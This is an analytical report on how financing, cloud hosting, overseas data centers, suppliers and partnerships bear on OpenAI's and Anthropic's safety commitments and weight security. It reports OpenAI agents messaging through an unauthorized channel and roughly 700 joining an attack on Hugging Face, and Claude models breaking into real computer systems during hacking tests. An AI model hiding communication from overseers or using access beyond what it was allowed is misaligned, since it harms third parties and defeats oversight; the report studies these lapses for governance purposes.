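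Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had earlier petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May 2025, before it had agreed on the final terms, OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). After the recapitalization, the company emphasized that the Foundation's shares and its right to more would position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

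This answers the complaint that the public was shortchanged better than it answers the complaint about safety. The more the Foundation's wealth depends on the share price, the more it stands to lose by delaying a release, yet it must decide whether to delay. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the right to additional shares adds to the problem because it rewards rapid growth. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not have this conflict because it has no financial stake.

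### The conditions in practice

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Some of the delays may have come before the recapitalization.

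The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the committee's oversight of development. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May 12. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible.

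None of these decisions concerned a release, so the committee could not use its clearest power. Its duty to oversee safety practices during development did apply, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The company has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The public evidence of noncompliance is weak. Staff may simply have misjudged the danger, and nobody has shown that directors put profit first.

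The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under the California agreement, the company must provide, free of charge, any staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable, so the agreement does not explain any lack of staff.

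OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2026 appear to have come from inside the company. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It cited the Preparedness Framework. It did not mention the committee then or when it announced the two-week training pause later that month. Fortune (2026) described the training pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns.

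In September, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers. Leadership can hold back a model without the attorneys general's conditions. Those conditions matter most when leadership wants to release a model and the committee does not. No such dispute has become public.

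The Foundation met the deadline for a second independent director on September 9 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He also joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, called the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

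OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. A prospectus would probably have to describe those rights, as Anthropic's described its compute commitments. Investors and the public might then learn which decisions the committee can block.

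## Storing model weights with cloud companies and abroad

Safety frameworks rarely mention decisions about where to store model weights, but OpenAI's safety committee might claim a right to block those decisions. Few AI companies own enough data centers to train their models and serve all their customers, so they rent machines from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hosting contract sets the price and the amount of computing power, and it also determines who is in a position to access the weights.

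A machine has to load a model's weights into memory to run the model. An AI company can encrypt the weights while it stores or moves them, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them before it can use them. In a rented data center, the cloud company owns or controls the building, employs the guards, maintains the hardware and runs the software that assigns work to particular machines. The AI company can add its own protections, but it still depends on the cloud company for all of this.

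A popular model also runs at many sites. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as secure as the least secure site.

Storing weights in rented data centers is not necessarily riskier than storing them in a company's own. Amazon and Google were guarding data centers long before today's AI companies existed. Amazon also runs separate clouds for secret and top secret government work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a special version of Claude on those clouds. An AI company that built its own sites would need its own guards, technicians and contractors, any of whom could also be a risk. However, the largest cloud companies develop AI models that compete with those they host, so they could gain more from the weights than a host with no competing models could.

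### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, grouped the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, applied to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" before it could treat such a model as secure.

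The policy's list of attackers included activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programs that attack many targets at once. Anthropic did not promise to stop state programs that target it specifically, or about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new kinds of attack.

A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems, and any insider working for a state.

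On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision". Eight days after the amendment, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers.

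Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. The level's other threshold concerned automated AI research, where the company worried mainly about sabotage by AI systems rather than stolen weights.

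The first reason is fairly persuasive, since a person who wants weapons advice would probably try to get around the filters before trying to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The second is weaker because a rival that stole a model capable of AI research could use it to build more dangerous models, whether or not the stolen one sabotaged anyone.

The amendment may also have weakened protection against outsiders, because a criminal who takes over an employee's account has the same access as the employee. The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the older standard when it needed to, but the company may instead have noticed a problem with the wording only when it prepared to apply the standard.

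### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia that would put Claude in Microsoft's data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, responded the same day with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He had sent roughly the same argument to Anthropic one or two months earlier.

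Habryka argued that the promise to withstand corporate espionage teams should cover any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since they are corporations. He pointed out that all three offered Claude in many regions, which implied that the weights were in many ordinary data centers and not only in specially secured ones.

He also argued that Anthropic probably could not independently verify who entered those buildings. A senior executive at a cloud company could therefore give a team physical access to the machines, and he thought a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on confidential inference, which aims to run models on machines whose operator can't read the weights. Habryka noted that most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centers. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

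He also considered whether the cloud companies might belong to the ten or so excluded groups. He thought they did not, because the theft he described would need neither a state's help nor a new kind of attack. And if Amazon and Google were skilled enough to be excluded, many other organizations would be too, which would bring the total well above ten.

Habryka based his argument on public information about where customers can use Claude and on general knowledge of data centers. He had not inspected a site or read a hosting contract. He was least sure about a claim he added in a postscript, that Microsoft's security was weak enough to let in a wider range of attackers.

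Habryka's complaint was that a policy has little value if the company can sign contracts that contradict it. He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious, and he was unsure whether better security at AI companies would be good for the world. He suggested that companies might spend less on racing to build the next model if rivals could easily steal it.

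### Anthropic's replies

Two Anthropic employees answered in the comments. One of them, deputy chief information security officer Jason Clinton, wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed models and that "cloud environments are no different". He said the company had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. He later told Habryka in a short email that the May amendment addressed the concerns in the post.

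Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the threat was out of scope because of the same amendment. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. With models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that threat.

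These replies are compatible, but together they offer less assurance than Clinton's does alone. Anthropic can apply the same standard at every site even if that standard does not cover some of the people who work there. So even if cloud sites get equal protection, the weights may not be safe from the cloud company.

### Who counts as an insider

The disagreement was about the meaning of "insiders." Habryka and the people he consulted took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Ordinary usage in the security field gives his reading some support, since a supplier's technician with a valid pass can do many of the same things as an employee.

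The text of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka's reading. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", so the most natural reading is that both are employees. The changelog explains the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". The policy's baseline security standard covers suppliers under "supply chain" and the insider-risk program under "workforce".

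Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. This shows that Anthropic expected the standard to apply at other companies' sites, though the clause doesn't define insiders. If Anthropic had meant to exclude the partner's most privileged staff, it probably would have said so.

Karnofsky's best argument is that if the standard exists to keep weapons advice from terrorists, it matters little whether an Amazon executive could obtain a copy of Claude. But the same reasoning would exclude every corporate espionage team, which the policy expressly includes, since a car manufacturer's spies are also unlikely to build a biological weapon.

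Habryka also pressed Karnofsky on what kind of access makes an insider sophisticated. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which many data center staff might have. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the policy was worded differently. The table shows how much the choice between these two definitions matters.

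| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Cloud company staff whom the promise leaves out | What Anthropic has to be protected against |
|---|---|---|
| Only an Anthropic employee with access to the systems | None | Anyone at the cloud company |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Probably few | Everyone else at the cloud company |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Possibly thousands | Only cloud staff without such access |

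Karnofsky's clarification weakened his first reply. Few executives or technicians at a cloud company are likely to have permission to handle Claude's weights, so under his definition most of the people in Habryka's scenario are in scope after all, and Anthropic would have to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that these people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of this.

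So Habryka has the better reading of the policy, but he did not show that Anthropic broke it. Whether it did depends on how well the protections work inside particular data centers, and Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to judge. The policy also let Anthropic decide how to interpret unintentionally ambiguous wording, which it would aim to clarify in the next update.

### Estimates of the risk

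Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Both figures are Habryka's guesses. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and he expected most people in the category to be Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic could plausibly justify the May amendment by arguing that 50 to 100 of its own employees, whom it had vetted, added little to the risk. That argument is much harder to make for thousands of people at several companies, most of whom Anthropic has never met.

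Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of such a theft at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was very costly to the company but happened anyway. There are good reasons for an estimate below 6 percent. An executive who approved the theft would risk prison, and customers would be reluctant to trust that company's cloud again. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they would damage their own investment.

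A low probability of attack makes the hosting contracts easier to defend as business decisions, but it does not affect whether Anthropic kept its promise. In its policy, Anthropic promised a level of protection against certain groups, regardless of how likely each was to attack.

### How later versions handled the question

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He added that the dispute was one of several things that had made him doubt whether so much detail was a good idea. Anthropic removed the detail in that next version, 3.0. Anthropic's current policy has no list of attackers, no definition of an insider and no clause on third-party environments.

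The remaining commitment is to maintain or improve on the existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. GovAI lists this among the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do. The policy's industry-wide recommendations at that threshold include precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to Karnofsky's view of what these models need. That term would not ordinarily cover theft by a corporate espionage team with inside help.

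The recommendations are much stricter for AI that can automate research. A developer should be able to show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. The phrase "other insiders" implies that some insiders are not employees. Anthropic counts AI systems as possible insiders elsewhere in the policy, but it never mentions the staff of cloud companies.

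Another recommendation is for companies to agree to a credible safety regime for the whole industry. Companies bound by it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google joined, Anthropic could host models there without having to defend them against Google. No such regime exists yet, so this could only solve the problem in the future.

Anthropic has moved details about attackers to its Risk Reports. In the February 2026 report, it again said that its ASL-3 protections covered corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, without limiting the term to "internal employees". This makes the wider reading somewhat easier to defend, but Anthropic did not say whether it had adopted it. It also listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places where its main commercial models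 run.

Anthropic also changed its stated reason for the exclusion. In May 2025, it argued that the threats did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In the February report, it instead acknowledged that it lacked this protection, writing that defending against such insiders required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The report lists ten notable security controls. Several apply mainly to Anthropic's own staff and equipment. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and only devices Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain them. Other controls, including limits on where in the cloud anyone can store weights, rely at least partly on tools that the cloud company provides. The controls probably do a lot to stop outside hackers and careless employees, but they offer less assurance about the cloud company, which owns the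 machines.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, again left sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers. It expected the problem to get harder, partly because new computing capacity was coming online at providers with uneven security. The incentive to steal weights was also growing as Anthropic closed off other ways to copy or misuse its models. The company attached caveats to six of its ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six controls they applied to.

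Because some providers may protect weights less well than others, a company's financial decisions can affect its security. Each large compute commitment can add sites, and sometimes a new host, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX did. A finance team that compares offers only by price and delivery date could leave the company's weights less protected, even if every model passes its tests.

### When a new host leads to a review

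Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer's review of deployment partnerships would probably have covered a deal like the one with Microsoft, because that deal let customers use Claude through another company's cloud. Anthropic also had to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but it did not have to do so before sending the weights to a new host.

The current policy doesn't require a new approval either, so outsiders might learn how a new host affects security only from the next Risk Report, if at all.

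Anthropic's legally required framework may eventually matter more, because the company says the framework also covers the protection of model weights. Under California's law, it doesn't matter whether a cloud executive counts as an insider, because the clause on the theft of weights applies to both internal and external parties. But Anthropic could comply by describing a limited defense and then maintaining it.

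### Stargate UAE

A data center abroad also gives the host country's government power over the machines, because that government controls the police, the courts and the border. It can pressure local companies and staff in ways that a contract may not prevent.

OpenAI accepted this kind of risk when it announced Stargate UAE on May 22, 2025, with the Emirati AI company G42 and with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati governments had announced a week earlier. The United Arab Emirates also agreed to invest in data centers in the United States.

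The plan gives American companies day-to-day control of the machines, which is safer than leaving them entirely to a local operator. But G42 has close ties to the state, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser. Anthropic's Amodei was willing to take Gulf money but opposed large data centers in the region for similar reasons.

### Conditions from export controls

The main outside check on the project came from US export controls. Shipping Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirates requires a license from the Commerce Department. In its May 2025 agreement with the US, the Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. In November 2025, the department authorized exports to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided the company met strict security and reporting requirements.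 Export licenses are generally confidential, so outsiders can't check the detailed terms.

Through these conditions, the US government mainly wants to know that the chips stay where they are and do not serve China's military or its AI companies. Guards and visitor checks would also help protect the weights, but a site could account for every chip and still have poor protection against someone copying a model.

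A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. On May 13, 2025, nine days before OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. This left companies largely free to decide which models to store abroad.

### OpenAI's framework and the choice of a site

Choosing a country or site for a data center does not trigger OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's security controls depend on a model's capability level, and OpenAI did not treat any model as High until July 2025. So even if the framework had applied to data centers, it would have required little when OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi in May 2025. By September 2026, well before the planned campus could be complete, OpenAI had a model at the Critical level.

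Anyone reviewing a data center therefore has to ask which models the company expects to run there over the life of the site, and whether the site could protect them. Nobody could have answered precisely in 2025, but OpenAI could have set conditions in advance, such as not storing a High model in Abu Dhabi until independent inspectors had approved the site.

OpenAI's existing rules would become relevant only when the company wanted to copy weights to the site. As with any move to a new data center, staff could then argue that the model's Safeguards Report was out of date, or the Foundation's safety committee could claim a right to approve the transfer.

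G42 has its own safety framework, one of the twelve that METR compared. This suggests some familiarity with the risks, but a framework that a developer writes for its own models does not necessarily protect models it hosts for other companies.

OpenAI could still use the Abu Dhabi site for less capable models and keep its most dangerous weights elsewhere. That choice becomes harder to maintain as the site grows, because customers will want the newest models and the partners will have paid for machines that can run them.

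## Buying from suppliers and contractors

Computing power is by far the most expensive thing AI companies buy, but some much smaller purchases can also weaken their safeguards. Companies buy training data and equipment such as laptops, build their systems partly from software components that other people wrote, and hire outside organizations to test their models. They also pay large numbers of people, called human labelers, to help train the models. A labeler might mark the better of two answers or write a good answer to a question from their own profession. Some labelers do red-teaming, trying to provoke a model into behaving badly so that the company can correct it. AI companies often use vendors to recruit labelers.

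Labelers and testers need access to models, sometimes before release. Sometimes they need the filters off, because a filter can hide what a model can do. Equipment and software carry a different risk, since tampered products can end up inside the company's own systems. Most purchases involve neither problem. For each kind of purchase, the table gives an ordinary example and one that could weaken a safeguard.

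| Purchase | Ordinary example | Example that could weaken a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Screens for a meeting room | Laptops that can log in to systems holding model weights |
| Software components | A tool that draws charts on a public website | A tool inside the system that filters or records requests |
| Training data | A licensed newspaper archive | Examples that teach a model what to refuse |
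| Human labelers | Rating a fixed set of answers | Open-ended conversations with an unfiltered model |
| Outside testing | A survey of customers | Hacking tests of an unreleased model |

The price of a purchase is a poor guide to its importance. Many software components are free, and a labeling contract may cost far less than a month of electricity. A company that reviews only its "major" contracts, as Anthropic's policy requires, could easily miss both.

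### What the companies require of suppliers

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 security measures. It planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and keep a list of approved hardware. It would also keep an inventory of its software, scan outside components before downloading them and require a record of their origin. Outside specialists would stage mock attacks, including some through a software supplier.

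The plans covered goods in detail but included little about suppliers' workers. No item covered data-labeling vendors or their staff. The closest item was a process for vetting partners whose work required looser safeguards than usual. Anthropic would judge how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its work would be.

Anthropic's current policy has no such list. Software suppliers come up only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which include "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to prevent theft of model weights. Under the recommendations, a developer should also be able to stop employees and contractors from getting around its internal rules on using models once AI can automate research. Anthropic may still be doing everything in the 2024 plans, but its policy lets it change the specifics as long as the protections remain as strong.

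OpenAI deals with contractors more directly. Under "insider threats", its Frontier Governance Framework lists screening and training for both employees and contractors. This avoids part of the dispute over Anthropic's old policy, because a person doesn't have to be on OpenAI's payroll to count as a possible insider. But OpenAI doesn't describe the screening or specify whether "contractors" includes a vendor's employees. If the term excludes them, the rule could miss most labelers.

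These are all security measures for protecting a company from suppliers it has already chosen. Apart from OpenAI's vetting of suppliers for High models, they have little effect on which suppliers a company chooses.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on April 2 that Mercor had confirmed a security breach. The attack came through a software component that Mercor used, so the AI companies had to worry about a weakness at their supplier's own supplier.

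The breach exposed personal information about Mercor's contractors, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and led to at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may also have revealed how AI companies train their models. That information could help a competitor catch up or an attacker learn how a company's systems work.

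Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach linked to LiteLLM. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic also investigated.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to requiring a review before such a purchase. Its illustrative measures for High-capability models include vetting suppliers, but it is unclear whether OpenAI vetted Mercor under this provision. Anthropic's policy would have required a review of a data contract only if Anthropic considered the contract major and signed it after the policy's wording changed in February 2026.

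The duties to report afterwards are also limited. Anthropic must include a supplier's breach in a Risk Report if the breach is material to its analysis of catastrophic risk. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month after the breach became public, the company investigates incidents and then determines whether the law or a voluntary commitment requires it to tell anyone outside the company.

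### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only a limited number of companies because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

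One member of the group either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one; Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, used the phrase "third party contractor". The group also relied on information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor. If this account is correct, a breach at one supplier made it easier to misuse access that came through another. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

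Anthropic described a similar incident in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at labeling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights and did not reach customer data. The dates and the model match Bloomberg's story, so this may be the same incident, but The Next Web does not connect the two.

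Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the contractors were unlikely to have been building biological weapons, but was more worried that someone might have collected the model's answers to train a copy.

California law probably did not require Anthropic to report the access. While the legislature was considering SB 53, its sponsors narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic's policy did call for disclosure in the next Risk Report, but that report came out on August 14, almost four months after Bloomberg's story.

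### Labelers without filters

The same Risk Report disclosed a much larger failure. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with its biological filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms that labelers used. A setting meant for internal use had switched them off, along with the records that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models.

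Anthropic had relied on its vendors to screen red-teamers. Many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker in Anthropic's analysis, and Anthropic concluded that such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

The company later had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

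This is fairly reassuring about most labelers but less so about red-teamers. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would have been hard to tell from an honest one, and staff read only a small share of those transcripts. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it changed its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said that other similar problems had become more likely.

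Anthropic's rules covered this case. Until February 2026, Anthropic could give trusted users weaker filters only if it used access controls and monitoring instead. The labeling platforms had weak screening and no records, so they appear to have fallen short of that standard for about nine months. The first Risk Report, in February 2026, missed the problem because Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk.

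Some of the 50,000 labelers might have noticed that the models answered questions they should have refused. But Anthropic's process for reporting violations is for its staff, and the California legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the law. A labeler who reported the problem would have had less protection than an Anthropic employee, and might also have worked for a vendor that wanted to keep its contract.

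### Outside testers

Companies hire outside testers to make their models safer, but the tests can also create risks. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an error in a third party's test environment had left the models with internet access, though they had been told they had none.

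The earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and later found a fourth incident from January.

These failures came after Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. That work did little to help when the weak point was at a supplier, and Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

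Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organizations until it had new practices in place. It asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By default, testers should run the model in a sealed environment without internet access and check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation. They should tell the model what it may and may not do, and monitor it in real time so that they can stop a test that goes beyond those limits. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests.

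The practices are not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy does set conditions for outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but these do not apply to testers and include no security standard for how reviewers store confidential information.

### A purchasing rule or a security standard

A security standard has practical advantages over a rule requiring purchase reviews. It applies for as long as the supplier does the work, and nobody has to pick out the few important contracts from thousands. It can also deal with changes that happen after the contract is signed. Reviewing Mercor before hiring it would probably not have prevented the breach, because the attackers tampered with the software component later.

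However, a company has to remember to apply the standard everywhere. Anthropic had rules for unfiltered access but overlooked the platforms where tens of thousands of people had such access. Someone who had to approve the labeling contracts might have asked what the labelers could do with the models and who would check their backgrounds. That person might still have missed the setting that turned off the filters, since no contract would mention it. Some of the contracts probably predated the filters, in which case a review at signing would have come too early to catch this.

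It would therefore make more sense to require a review when a supplier's access changes than when a company signs a contract. A company would then need a review whenever it gave outsiders a model with reduced safeguards, installed a supplier's product in a system that holds weights or runs filters, or introduced a new model or safeguard that changed what an existing supplier could reach. Anthropic's new practices for testers already work somewhat like this, because they depend on the access a tester receives and require checks before each evaluation.

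Some problems with suppliers have nothing to do with security. A testing firm with excellent security could still go easy on a customer whose business it depends on. Meta suspended its relationship with Mercor after a breach, but a company could depend so heavily on one data supplier that it could not do the same. Only a review of the choice of supplier would catch these problems, and it would have to happen before the company became dependent.

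Few suppliers need an unfiltered model or access to the most sensitive systems. Anthropic could cover those that do under its existing duty to review major contracts if it defined "major" by the access a contract gives as well as by its size, and repeated the review when that access changed. Reviewing every purchase would be slow and mostly pointless, and staff would soon treat it as a formality.

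## Partnerships and military contracts

Unlike a supplier, which gets access to a model to work for the company that made it, a partner offers the model to its own users and may also want to decide when to release it or which limits to keep. Two disputes centered on who makes those decisions. In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public in India before a joint safety board had approved it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to exclude the company from defense work.

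### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for its Bing search engine, Office, Windows and cloud service. Lokmat Times, summarizing a report in The Wall Street Journal, wrote that a few Microsoft teams had access to the model weights. Microsoft could therefore probably launch a product based on an OpenAI model with little further help from OpenAI.

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such launches. In a submission to the UK government before its AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that they had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. They had also agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Each review included an effort to discover what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier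 models, including GPT-4.

This was an early form of the if-then mechanism, two years before the first frontier safety framework. "Downstream deployment" presumably includes a launch by a partner, such as Microsoft adding a model to Bing. If so, the board's scope covered a decision that most published frameworks still don't address directly.

### The test in India

Bing's chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Semafor reported that early testers had noticed problems. It also criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing its test of the chatbot in India or what it had learned there.

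The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the test without the safety board's approval. Microsoft initially denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although the board approved it later.

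The New Yorker revisited the episode in an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance.

Since Microsoft's correction, the lack of prior approval is no longer seriously in dispute. OpenAI's role is less clear. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly with Bing, but that advice may have concerned the public launch in 2023 rather than the test. Windows Central reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman did not tell the company's directors about the test at a meeting he attended. If a partner had ignored OpenAI's safety advice, the directors would have had good reason to want to know.

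It is also unclear why Microsoft did not seek approval first. It may have considered a small experiment with an unfinished model too minor to count as a release. Nothing suggests the test put anyone in serious danger, and a frontier safety framework limited to catastrophic risks might not have prevented it. But a review before the test might have prepared both companies for the behavior that embarrassed them in February.

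### What binds a partner

In 2022 Microsoft was subject to the joint board's process, its own Responsible AI Standard and its contract with OpenAI, whose terms on testing are not public. The board's process appears to have covered the test, but the board could not stop a partner that already had the model. No penalty for skipping the review is publicly known.

Current frameworks mainly govern what the developer does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would cover an early test by a partner only if OpenAI treated the test as one of its own deployments. Google's assessment before a first external release could apply when Google gives a model to a partner, unless the partner counts as a trusted tester.

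Anthropic can set conditions for a partner when it reviews a deployment partnership. The Responsible Scaling Officer could insist on a term that forbids the partner from launching a model without Anthropic's approval, but the policy does not require one. Since February 2026, the policy has also had no clause on safeguards in a partner's environment.

None of these documents can bind a partner that has not agreed to it. A partner may have its own framework, as Microsoft now does, but the developer does not control how the partner interprets it. The developer's best protection is the contract, which could keep an unreleased model on the developer's systems until the review is complete, or make the partner's license depend on approval.

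### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

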